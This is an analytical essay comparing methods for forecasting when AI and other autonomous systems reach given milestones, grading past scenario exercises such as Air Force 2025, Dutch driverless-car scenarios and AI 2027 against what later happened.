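In reply to Tetlock's results, Heuer and Pherson argue that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline futures a policymaker may have to deal with, not to predict. Bobby W. (2019), in *The Limits of Prediction*, develops this case from inside the CIA. He compares analysts to football scouts, who describe the opposing team's strengths but can't tell the coach what the score will be. He argues that analysts are good at extending current trends, but nobody can say exactly when a trend will break. Policymakers can therefore use a good set of scenarios to see what the outcome depends on.

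Bobby W. nevertheless wants analysts to judge how likely each scenario is, because a list without probabilities or signposts only confuses the reader. He also advises against writing a scenario as a tidy sequence of events, since the future rarely unfolds that way and several paths can lead to the same result. This advice would reduce the conjunction fallacy. A scenario that describes what machines would need to complete month-long tasks, such as enough compute and good training environments, has fewer steps whose combined probability a reader could overrate than a story about a particular company in a particular month.

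Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, puts more weight on transparency. A structured assessment leaves a record that others can check and analysts can learn from, even if it makes the analysts only slightly more accurate. This is a good reason to write down the drivers and weights in a timeline forecast. Gustafson also claims that the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, but this claim is about accuracy and needs the same kind of evidence as any other accuracy claim.

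The defenders are right about exercises, like NATO's, that only test a plan. But once a group gives the milestone a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, it is fair to ask whether the exercise improved or worsened that estimate.

Language models make the question more pressing, because they can write a detailed scenario in seconds. In an early test, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked ChatGPT about events in 2022, after its training data ended. They asked either for a direct prediction or for a story set in the future whose characters looked back on the event. With GPT-4, the stories gave more accurate answers, most clearly for the winners of major Academy Awards. This may be only because the model was more likely to give a definite answer in fiction, so the result doesn't show that it reasoned better when it told stories.

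It also doesn't show how such stories affect human readers. A group that asks a model for 50 paths to autonomy could repeat the Canadian problem on a larger scale, since each path would remind readers of some reason to expect an early date. The group could easily test for this by randomly giving half its members the stories and the other half only the data on the drivers, then scoring both halves on questions that resolve within a few months, such as the next time horizon METR reports.

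## How earlier scenario exercises about autonomy turned out

The questions in the forecasting experiments stayed open for a few months at most, but a forecast about autonomy can take decades to check. A few older scenario exercises have now reached, or nearly reached, the years they looked ahead to. Their record is the closest thing to a long-term test of the method.

### How to score a set of scenarios

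Anyone looking back at an old set can ask four questions:

- Did the outcome fall within the range of the scenarios?
- Were the drivers that the authors chose the ones that mattered?
- How far off were the dates?
- Did the indicators give warning?

If a set of scenarios is wide enough, what actually happens will almost certainly fall within its range. For example, if one scenario has driverless cars everywhere by 2030 and another has none before 2060, almost any outcome will fit between them. Authors can make a miss even less likely by allowing mixtures of their scenarios, as the UK's Government Office for Science does.

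Forecasters who state their dates as ranges have a standard way to penalise width, called the interval score:

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\; l - x,\; x - u)$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the two ends of the range, $x$ is the outcome, and $1-\alpha$ is the stated probability that the range contains it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each year by which the outcome misses the range adds ten points to the score. The running example's 80% range, from August 2027 to August 2030, scores 3 if the milestone is reached within it and 13 if the milestone is reached a year after it ends. A range from 2025 to 2045 scores 20 even if it contains the outcome. The narrow range does worse than that only if it misses by more than 1.7 years.

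Most scenario writers don't give the probability that the outcome will fall within their range, so nobody can compute this score without making up a probability. But the formula shows why a 20-year window deserves little credit for containing the outcome.

The other three questions are harder for a vague scenario to pass. Judging the drivers takes some hindsight, though, and few authors publish indicators that anyone could check.

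### Driverless vehicles

Driverless cars have the longest record of missed dates. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), written with Boston Consulting Group, says that until very recently forecasters expected autonomous vehicles to be everywhere in the 2020s. It reports that robotaxis operated on a large scale in one city in 2020, three in 2021 and six in 2024, all in the United States or China. It forecast at least 13 such cities by 2026 and 40 to 80 by 2035.

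Dutch researchers made a more careful set of forecasts in *Development and transport implications of automated vehicles in the Netherlands* (2017). Milakis and colleagues held three workshops with experts and built four scenarios by combining fast or slow technological development with government policy that supports or restricts automated vehicles. Across the scenarios, fully automated cars go on sale between 2025 and 2045. The share of automated vehicles is 1% to 11% in 2030, when most still need a driver on standby, and 7% to 61% in 2050.

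The range of sale dates could still prove correct, but it has barely been tested. No car that can drive itself everywhere is on sale, and the range does not end for another 19 years.

The shares for 2030 are a better test because they could soon prove wrong. The World Economic Forum expects only about 4% of new private cars worldwide to have Level 4 features in 2035, and Level 3 cars to remain a small fraction of sales. Shares of all cars on the road will be lower still, because people keep cars for many years. The Dutch share in 2030 will therefore probably be near the bottom of the range or below it. If so, even a fairly cautious group will have leaned toward fast adoption, despite working with a range whose top was 11 times its bottom.

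The two axes, technology and policy, look like good choices. When the World Economic Forum varied the assumptions behind its 4% figure, a technological breakthrough raised it the most, to 7.5%, and strict regulation after serious accidents lowered it the most, to about 0.5%. But the matrix has no axis for cost, and cost explains much of the delay. A Level 2 system costs less than $700, while a Level 3 or 4 system costs $7,000 to $10,000. Robotaxi companies also have to map each city, adapt their software to it, win its regulators' approval and build depots there. Several large carmakers gave up on robotaxis and went back to driver assistance.

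*Paths to a self-driving future* (2020), Connected Automated Driving's short summary of another study, does consider affordability. It calls a self-driving future highly probable if technology develops rapidly, the cars are affordable and attractive, and their effects on society are good, but adds that "showstoppers" may get in the way. This is a useful checklist of factors, but the forecast can't be proved wrong, because if the cars don't come, the failure can always be attributed to an unmet condition or a showstopper.

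The early optimists seem to have confused capability with use. Waymo's taxis drove themselves in part of Phoenix in 2020, so a forecast of driverless cars by 2020 was right about capability in one favourable place. A forecast of driverless cars everywhere by 2030 looks at least a decade too early. The number of cities with driverless taxis grew sixfold from 2020 to 2024, doubling about every 19 months. If the World Economic Forum had extrapolated that pace, it would have predicted over 800 cities for 2035. It forecast slower growth, equivalent to a doubling every three to four years, because each new city takes so much time and money.

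Autonomous trucks face fewer obstacles on fixed motorway routes between depots, and several companies had begun running them commercially by early 2025. Even so, the World Economic Forum expects them to make up at most about 30% of new American trucks on the best-suited routes in 2035.

The number of cities with robotaxis would have been a good indicator. A forecaster who expected robotaxis everywhere by 2030 could have written down in 2020 that at least 20 cities should have them by 2024. When only six did, the forecaster would have revised the forecast with more than half of the decade left.

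### Air Force 2025

In the mid-1990s the US Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, asked a group of officers to look 30 years ahead. Their study filled ten volumes and 3,300 pages. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Air Force 2025* (1996), a magazine account, the team used three axes: whether America looks outward or inward, how fast technology advances and spreads, and whether world power is concentrated or dispersed.

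Three axes form a box with eight corners. The team named four of them and wrote a "plausible history" for each:

| Future | America | Technology | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulliver's Travails | Outward | Modest progress | Dispersed |
| Zaibatsu | Inward | Rapid progress | Concentrated in corporations |
| Digital Cacophony | Outward | Advanced and widespread | Dispersed |
| King Khan | Inward | Gradual progress | Concentrated in a Chinese-led bloc |

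All four futures pair an outward-looking America with dispersed power or an inward-looking one with concentrated power. None of the four therefore has the United States staying engaged abroad while facing one or two very strong rivals, which fairly describes its position toward China for much of the 2010s and early 2020s. The team did add two more futures on request, and one lay near the middle of the box.

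It would be unfair to fault the study for this, because the team chose its futures to be stressful. Colonel Joseph Engelbrecht, who led the team, said the futures "do not represent the 'most likely' potential futures". The team then looked for equipment that would be valuable in all of them. It compared 43 candidate systems and called ten essential, including two uninhabited aircraft, one for combat and one for reconnaissance.

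Only the choice of equipment and a few plain predictions that the team made outside the scenarios can be checked against later events. The team predicted, for example, that as uninhabited machines became more important, people would increasingly direct operations from a distance, "in the loop" instead of "in the cockpit".

| What the team described | What existed by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance aircraft without a crew that stay up for long periods | In service for over 20 years, for example the Global Hawk |
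| Combat aircraft without a crew that loiter for 24 hours or more and turn far harder than a pilot could survive | The Reaper, which can loiter for about a day but turns gently; jet-powered prototypes had been flying since 2002, but none had entered US service |
| Swarms of millimetre-sized attack robots with full autonomy | None in service |
| A piloted spaceplane that reaches orbit in a single stage | None; the military's X-37B carries no crew and needs a rocket to launch it |

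The team was right about the direction for aircraft, but it was extending a trend, because the Predator, a reconnaissance drone, had already flown over Bosnia in 1995. The team did much worse where no such aircraft or robot existed yet. For example, Engelbrecht expected more crewed vehicles in space, but the Air Force never got one.

"Uninhabited" is also a weaker milestone than "autonomous". A crew on the ground flies the Reaper, so it fits the prediction about directing operations from a distance but is little evidence about machines that carry out a mission unaided. Of the four systems in the table, the team described only the attack robots as fully autonomous, and those are the furthest from existing.

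The study used a single year, 2025, for every system, so it can't show how accurately the team would have predicted when each one would arrive. It lists the Global Hawk, which was flying before 2000, under the same year as the attack robots, which may not arrive before 2050.

In "Crossroads 2015", the other future added on request, Russia tries to seize Ukraine. Russia did something close to this when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. But a reader can expect to find a few striking hits in six long stories, so a fair score would count every detail, including misses such as the Chinese-led bloc that absorbs Malaysia and Singapore. Crossroads 2015 came nearest to an indicator, because the team thought America's response to the crisis would help determine which of the later futures developed.

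### The UK's AI scenarios after three years

The Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. They describe 2030, so it is too early to judge their accuracy, but the replacement shows which parts became outdated.

The office reviewed its five critical uncertainties, decided that they still captured the main questions, and adjusted them only slightly. It rewrote everything else, including all the evidence and all five stories. To explain why, it pointed to METR's 50% time horizon, which had risen from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

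| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI is no longer likely to "conclusively disappoint" |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability score cut from 3 to 1, to represent a slowdown |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety cut from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
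| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth, a new and more hopeful story, took its place |

Some of these changes correct the old scenarios and have little to do with new facts about AI. The office raised adoption in the workforce scenario because widespread job losses would require many more firms to use AI, which was just as true in 2023. Other changes arise because the office scores capability relative to the AI of the day, so Open Frontier's drop in capability score from 3 to 1 doesn't mean its AI is weaker than in the 2023 version.

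The bottom of the new range may already be out of date. In both slow scenarios, AI systems in 2030 do software tasks that would take an experienced person days, and progress slows only after 2028. But by November 2026, according to press reports of METR's update, the best models could already finish tasks that take about a working week, though probably only half the time. The slow scenarios could still be right about reliability or messier kinds of work, but their description of task length held up for about five months.

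In the office's scenario where progress continues at its current pace, AI is able by 2030 to do tasks that could take a month or longer. This is close to the milestone in the running example, although the office gives no success rate.

Officials who used the set judged for themselves how likely the scenarios were. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for health policy, treated highly capable AI as a given, and kept only the three scenarios in which progress continues or accelerates. That may have been sensible, but it meant the department did not test its plans against a slowdown in AI progress.

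### "What 2026 looks like"

Some forecasters write one detailed scenario instead of several. This gives up the main advantage of alternative futures analysis, which is showing readers more than one way things could go, but it makes the result much easier to grade.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 looks like" on LessWrong in 2021. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the earlier years had happened as he described. This method keeps the story consistent, but an error in an early year can carry into all the later ones.

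Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that Kokotajlo got everything in his earlier scenario right, then lists exceptions. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but this happened in late 2022. It had AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which also happened in late 2022. The expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen, and Kokotajlo acknowledged in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the remark about propaganda being less effective than feared referred to this scenario.

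The two dated forecasts that he got wrong were both too late, one by about a year and a half and the other by more than two years. Measured from 2021, each event took less than half as long as he had expected. The driverless-car forecasts, by contrast, were too early.

There are two reasons to discount the praise somewhat. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge. People also remember this forecast because it did well, and nobody has counted the scenarios from 2021 that did badly. A proper test would compare the forecast with what well-informed people already expected at the time.

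### How AI 2027's authors grade it

The next scenario, *AI 2027*, was published in April 2025. In *The AI 2027 Report*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call it their best guess at how superhuman AI could arrive, informed by trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback. In the story, a fictional company automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

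In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, another of the five authors, says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people something to examine and test. He also says that the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Not all five shared that median. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), one of them called the scenario roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning that he gave about a four in five chance to slower progress. A finding that reality is behind the scenario would therefore be consistent with his forecast.

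In February 2026 two of the authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first year with events. For each quantity they estimated a pace multiplier, which is 1 if reality keeps up with the story and 0.5 if it moves half as fast. A simple version is

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the scenario took to reach a value}}{\text{time reality took to reach it}}$$

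OpenAI's market value, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, a leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so progress was about 0.33 times as fast as predicted. The scenario team calculated 0.44 for valuation. The choice of dates matters a great deal over such short periods, since three months against seven would give 0.43.

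| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two versions of the curve | Growing steadily | 1.04, or 0.66 on the curve first published |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Continued growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |
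| AI's speed-up of AI software research | Already well under way | Lower than assumed from the start | 0.17 |

There are two figures for the time horizon because the first published graph contained an error. Actual time horizons kept up with the curve that the authors say their model implied, but not with the curve in that graph.

The authors averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. They summarise this as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have made their own scenario look better, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They reasonably rejected that method because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less informative about timelines than what AI can do.

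The grade then becomes a forecast:

$$\text{new date} = \text{start} + \frac{\text{scenario date} - \text{start}}{\text{pace}}$$

In the scenario, the explosive phase runs from January 2027, 21 months after publication, to December 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the phase runs from December 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the phase to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

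In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the grade to between 70% and 90% and used 75% as a working figure. Faster progress explains only part of the increase, because they also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly. At 75%, they expect the automated coder in mid-2027. The same arithmetic would give about November 2027 for the somewhat more demanding "superhuman coder", which the scenario reaches in March 2027.

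They also listed clear misses. In the story, China's government combines its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, which did not happen. The survey they had chosen to track how much the public cares about AI showed no change, and they called this their largest error.

### What critics object to

Second Thoughts argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, and that the more important measure was how much AI was speeding up its own development, which had advanced at only 17% of the expected pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% is misleading because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. By their revised estimate, the actual speed-up started below the scenario's but then rose at a similar rate.

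To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose the speed-up rises from 1.20x to 1.50x over ten months in the scenario, but from 1.00x to 1.25x in reality. The actual gain is 0.25, or 83% of the expected 0.30. But measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.20x, the gain is only 0.05, or 17%.

The critic accepted the explanation and corrected the post. The reply is right about the rate, but a wrong starting value is still an error and delays the date, as a wrong starting value for METR's horizon would in the running example. This also suggests reporting the starting point and the growth rate separately.

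A more serious objection is that the grade covers the part that was easy to predict. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, with ordinary progress until early 2027 and a huge leap afterwards, and pointed out that getting the ordinary part right doesn't make the leap likely. The blog's author agrees that people make similar predictions about the period before AI is much stronger, whether or not they expect an intelligence explosion. A good grade for 2025 therefore has low diagnostic value as an indicator, because it was likely on both views. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before AI is that strong, but he and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the leap would begin in 2027.

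Self-grading is also a weakness, mainly for the qualitative claims. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked most of these as on pace, but they admit that one passage was already true when they published it. One reader noted that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade a claim that a model shares its developer's goals. Self-grading is less of a problem for the numbers, because Lifland and Kokotajlo published them all in a spreadsheet that others can recalculate.

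In a 2025 survey, forecasters predicted that the best SWE-bench score at the end of the year would be 88%, and it was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* also overestimated the SWE-bench score, but its revenue forecast was closer than theirs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a reason not to read too much into the benchmark result. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about dates, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of progress toward human-level AI.

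### What has come due since

As of 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had not posted a newer grading on its blog, but two of the scenario's figures for the end of 2026 can already be compared with evidence.

AI's contribution to research may have caught up with the scenario, which has AI speeding up AI software research 1.9x by the end of 2026. METR's study of Anthropic implies a speed-up of roughly 1.8x in October, although the estimate covers one company and has a wide range.

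Judged by time horizon, however, the scenario looks too fast. Its curve, which matched reality in early 2026, has the 80% horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of that year. The running example puts the horizon at about 12 hours in January 2027. If that is right, the scenario is 3.3 doublings ahead of reality, or 13 months at four months per doubling. An accelerating curve looks much like a non-accelerating one at first, so a pace of 1.04 in the first year was weak evidence that the acceleration would come.

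Kokotajlo and his coauthors lengthened their timelines during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, within months of their giving the scenario a grade of 65%.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* also registers predictions against the scenario, from a sceptic's point of view: by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened, and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Recording these predictions was a good idea, but METR's finding at Anthropic already shows why readers will disagree about whether the second came true. One reader could count a near-doubling of research speed as meaningful self-improvement, and another could reply that people still choose the research and run the company.

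## Comparison with other structured forecasting methods

Forecasters also estimate when machines will reach given levels of autonomy by running Delphi panels, surveying experts, holding forecasting tournaments, extending trends or modelling computing power. Most of these methods give a date or a probability more directly than scenarios do. A group can use one of them instead of scenarios, or use it to supply the probabilities and dates that scenarios lack.

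### Delphi panels

In a Delphi panel, experts answer a set of questions separately, a facilitator summarises the answers, and the experts answer again after reading the summary. They usually don't know who gave which answer, so the most senior person has no more influence than anyone else. The result is a set of opinions and a measure of how closely the experts agree.

In *United States Air Force Applications of Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, Sigala (2019) used the method to forecast the autonomy of military aircraft. He recruited Air Force specialists who operate, buy or research unmanned aircraft. Over two rounds, he asked them which missions these aircraft could carry out in the next 20 years, and how autonomously. They named missions including aerial refuelling, cargo delivery and missile defence, and predicted a level of autonomy for each.

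The experts also estimated how long it would take to overcome the obstacles. To turn these estimates into a date for a mission, a forecaster has to know which obstacles the mission depends on. If three obstacles will take 5, 8 and 12 years to overcome, a mission that depends on all three has to wait 12 years. One group of obstacles concerned the difficulty of discussing autonomy at all, although Sigala had given the panel a written guide to its levels. Nobody can score the whole forecast until its 20-year period ends in 2039.

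Delphi panels are often small. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, held a Delphi on which questions and methods AI forecasters should prioritise. They invited 32 experts; 15 took part and 12 finished the second round. With so few people, two or three strong opinions can noticeably shift an average. The panel considered statistical methods more promising than expert judgement, but also saw value in combining the two.

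A Delphi panel makes the most sense when a few people hold most of the knowledge and nobody publishes useful data, as with military aircraft. It can also produce the list of drivers that a scenario exercise starts from.

### Expert surveys

In a survey, hundreds or thousands of people answer the same questionnaire once. The results give a median date and show how widely opinions differ, but respondents don't see each other's reasons or get a chance to revise their answers.

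AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2022, the median respondent saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, the median date was 2047, which cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24. A forecast that can move so far in one year was not very firm. Sarma and colleagues mention evidence, from limited data, that people tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked.

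A median forecast does not show how widely experts disagree. In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

Surveys are the right method for finding out what AI researchers believe, but they are a weak basis for decisions that depend on when a milestone will be reached. Although the researchers know the technology, they have no track record of predicting when milestones like these will be reached, and those who respond may be unusually optimistic about their field.

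### Forecasting tournaments and Metaculus

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probabilities of precisely worded events, revise their estimates whenever they like, and receive a score once the outcomes are known. Organisers can then give more weight to the forecasters with the best records.

This method has by far the best evidence of accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament, tested several ways of combining forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd's combined forecast by about 10% on the squared-distance score, where lower is better. Prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of "superforecasters", the tournament's top performers, beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If these gains multiply, the superforecaster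 teams scored 39% to 50% lower than the crowd. The project also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%.

Tetlock and the policy researcher Peter Scoblic concede in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that even the best forecasters become hard to distinguish from random guessers three to five years out. A tournament can therefore reasonably handle a question about the next two years or so, such as the chance that machines will complete month-long software tasks by the end of 2028, but not a longer-range question such as the full automation of human labour.

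Metaculus, a public forecasting site, is well calibrated on the short-term questions settled so far, but its long-range forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has not been stable. Its users' median date for AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues add that a platform has to replace a broad idea like AGI with tests that someone can check. These tests are usually easier to meet than AGI itself, which makes the forecast dates earlier.

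Discussion doesn't always resolve disagreements between forecasters. In a tournament on threats to human survival, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured debate.

Tournament organisers can also ask forecasters how one development would affect another. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* programme aimed to forecast technical milestones with combinatorial prediction markets, in which people can bet on combinations of events. Such a market could be used to estimate, for example, how much a chip shortage would lower the chance of reaching an autonomy milestone, whereas cross-impact analysts have to ask a few experts for that estimate.

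### Trend extrapolation

Extrapolation needs a series of past measurements and an assumption about how the series will continue. It produces a date, and also a range of dates if the forecaster models the errors.

Trend extrapolation's most famous success in AI was in chess. In the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. They had a scale that everyone accepted, 30 years of data and a target only two years away, a combination that few autonomy milestones offer.

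Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is a less clear example of successful forecasting. The chip industry adopted the trend as an official roadmap, so companies were partly working to make the forecast come true.

Forecasters who extrapolate trends also have to choose which part of the record to extend. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that AI would be able to complete week-long projects by the late 2020s on METR's long-run trend, and could do so as early as late 2026 or early 2027 on the faster recent trend. The press reports of METR's November results fit the faster trend better, at least for a 50% success rate.

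Extrapolation is the best starting point, and is often sufficient, when the data measure the milestone itself and the date is near. But it can't predict a break in the trend. The dates in the running example are also extrapolations, with a different pace for each scenario.

### Compute-based models

Compute-based models estimate how much computing power a milestone requires and when developers will have it. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model (2020) based its requirement on estimates of the computing done by the human brain. It gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that could transform the economy. Later versions with newer data on algorithms and compute give central dates around 2030.

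Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several powers of ten. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of $k$ and effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the date is wrong by

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

A thousandfold error moves the forecast date by only two years at today's growth of about 30x a year, but by ten years at 2x a year. These models are therefore less sensitive to such errors than their inputs suggest while growth is fast, but much more sensitive if growth slows before the milestone.

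Tom Davidson's model (2023) adds the feedback from AI systems that help with AI research. It shows that much of the disagreement about how suddenly AI will advance is about how fast AI will take over research tasks. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model.

The AI Futures Project bases its dates on things people can observe in AI companies instead of on the brain. Its three anchors are METR's time horizons, coding uplift (how much faster programmers work with AI) and revenue.

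Each anchor has a different weakness. The horizons come from well-defined tasks that a computer can score. Programmers misjudge their own uplift, as METR's 2025 trial showed. Revenue reflects work that customers will pay for, but also depends on prices and how quickly firms adopt new tools. Agreement among the three would be more convincing than any of them alone.

As an example of the revenue anchor, suppose an automated coder would earn its developer $500 billion a year, and the developer earned about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. If revenue triples every year, it reaches $500 billion in December 2028. Halving the required revenue brings the date forward by less than eight months. If revenue only doubles every year, the date moves back to August 2030. The date depends more on the growth rate than on the required revenue, and the same is true of forecasts based on time horizons.

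Compute-based models are most useful for "what if" questions, such as how long a limit on chip exports would delay a milestone, because they explicitly link causes to dates. They contribute little to the central estimate of the date for a milestone that METR measures almost directly.

### The methods side by side

The costs in this table are rough. Those for alternative futures analysis come from the NATO and Stratfor exercises.

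| Method | Gives a date | Gives a probability | Can be scored | Handles breaks in trend | Shows causal assumptions | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative futures analysis | Only with an extra step | Only with weights | Only with dates and weights | Well, if someone imagines the break | Partly, in the stories | From a facilitator, two scribes and a group for a short workshop to a core team for three or four months |
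| Delphi panel | If asked | If asked | If the questions are precise | Through the experts' judgement | Partly, in written answers | A dozen or more experts and a few facilitators, for weeks or months |
| Expert survey | Yes | Yes | Yes, often decades later | Through the experts' judgement | No | Hundreds or thousands of respondents, for months |
| Tournament | Yes | Yes | Yes, soon for short questions | Reacts quickly afterwards | Rarely | Hundreds of forecasters or more, continuously |
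| Trend extrapolation | Yes | With a model of the errors | Yes | No | Few to show | One analyst for a day, once somebody has collected the data |
| Compute-based model | Yes | Usually | Yes | Only breaks built into the model | Yes | A few researchers, for months |

Scenarios are most useful for breaks in trend and least useful for dates and probabilities. Forecasting tournaments have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, which is why several organisations have tried to combine the two methods.

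### Current dates and what they refer to

The most quoted forecasts differ by decades, but they are for different achievements. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and Metaculus's were on its question list in July 2026.

| Who | When asked | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | An AI system that could replace a leading AI company's coding staff | Mid-2028 |
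| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | The first general AI system, a harder set that includes robotics | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

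Much of the spread in forecast dates comes from differences in definition. An automated coder still needs people to decide what to research, and it doesn't need to be good at law or nursing, so a forecast of 2028 for an automated coder is compatible with a forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every human task. Metaculus asked both of its questions in the same month, yet their forecast dates are four years apart.

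The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and the 2050 date applies only if it does. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so these experts would put the date for an even chance after 2050.

Even specialists mix the definitions up. In one place Sarma and colleagues describe the AI Impacts milestone as machines outperforming people at every task, and in another as machines doing most professions as well as a typical person. The second, easier wording belongs to an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. (Language models drafted most of that report's prose, and the researchers checked it.)

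Some of the disagreement is real. The institute's milestone should be easier to reach than the one in the AI Impacts survey because it leaves out physical work, yet the institute's experts, answering three years later, gave a later date. The split over the Millennium Prize Problems is also real, since everyone answered the same question.

The main dispute is about whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough to reach human-level AI. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects AI systems that help build their successors to reach the level of Nobel laureates within a year or two of January 2026. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, argues that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, and that human-level AI needs a different design. A second dispute is about how quickly capable AI would change the economy, which doesn't necessarily affect when AI becomes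 capable.

Several of these medians, or at least the reasoning behind them, are now out of date. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered in 2023, before the best AI systems could do even five-minute software tasks reliably. Cotra's original date of 2050 assumed slower progress in algorithms and compute than soon occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute itself said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This does not prove that AI will take over every occupation before 2047, because progress on tests may be a poor guide to progress on the hardest jobs. But a forecaster should not average a 2023 survey with a 2026 forecast as if both used the same evidence.

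### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Scoblic and Tetlock argue that scenarios cover so much that a policymaker can't tell what to prepare for, while a single forecast may be too narrow to matter. For example, knowing the chance of one naval skirmish isn't enough to judge how threatening China will be in 20 years.

The proposed solution is to write a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. For example, "Will METR report an 80% time horizon of at least 50 hours by 30 September 2027?" passes if the group has also agreed which tasks count, but "Will AI agents become reliable?" does not. The questions should distinguish between the scenarios and differ enough that one surprise doesn't change all the answers.

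An ordinary indicator changes only after something happens, but a forecast of it can change months earlier. If good forecasters raise the probability of the 50-hour report from 30% to 60% in the spring, the group has a warning before the autumn.

The questions still need careful thresholds. One of Scoblic and Tetlock's example questions for a future of Chinese dominance is whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Growth that fast was unlikely even in a very successful China, so analysts would learn almost nothing from a "no".

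In *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, built a four-quadrant matrix from tensions between the United States and China and the fortunes of the AI industry. CSET dropped the quadrant in which both decline because experts considered it unlikely. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise and the industry grows. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry booms while tensions ease. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise while the industry declines and comes to rely on defence money.

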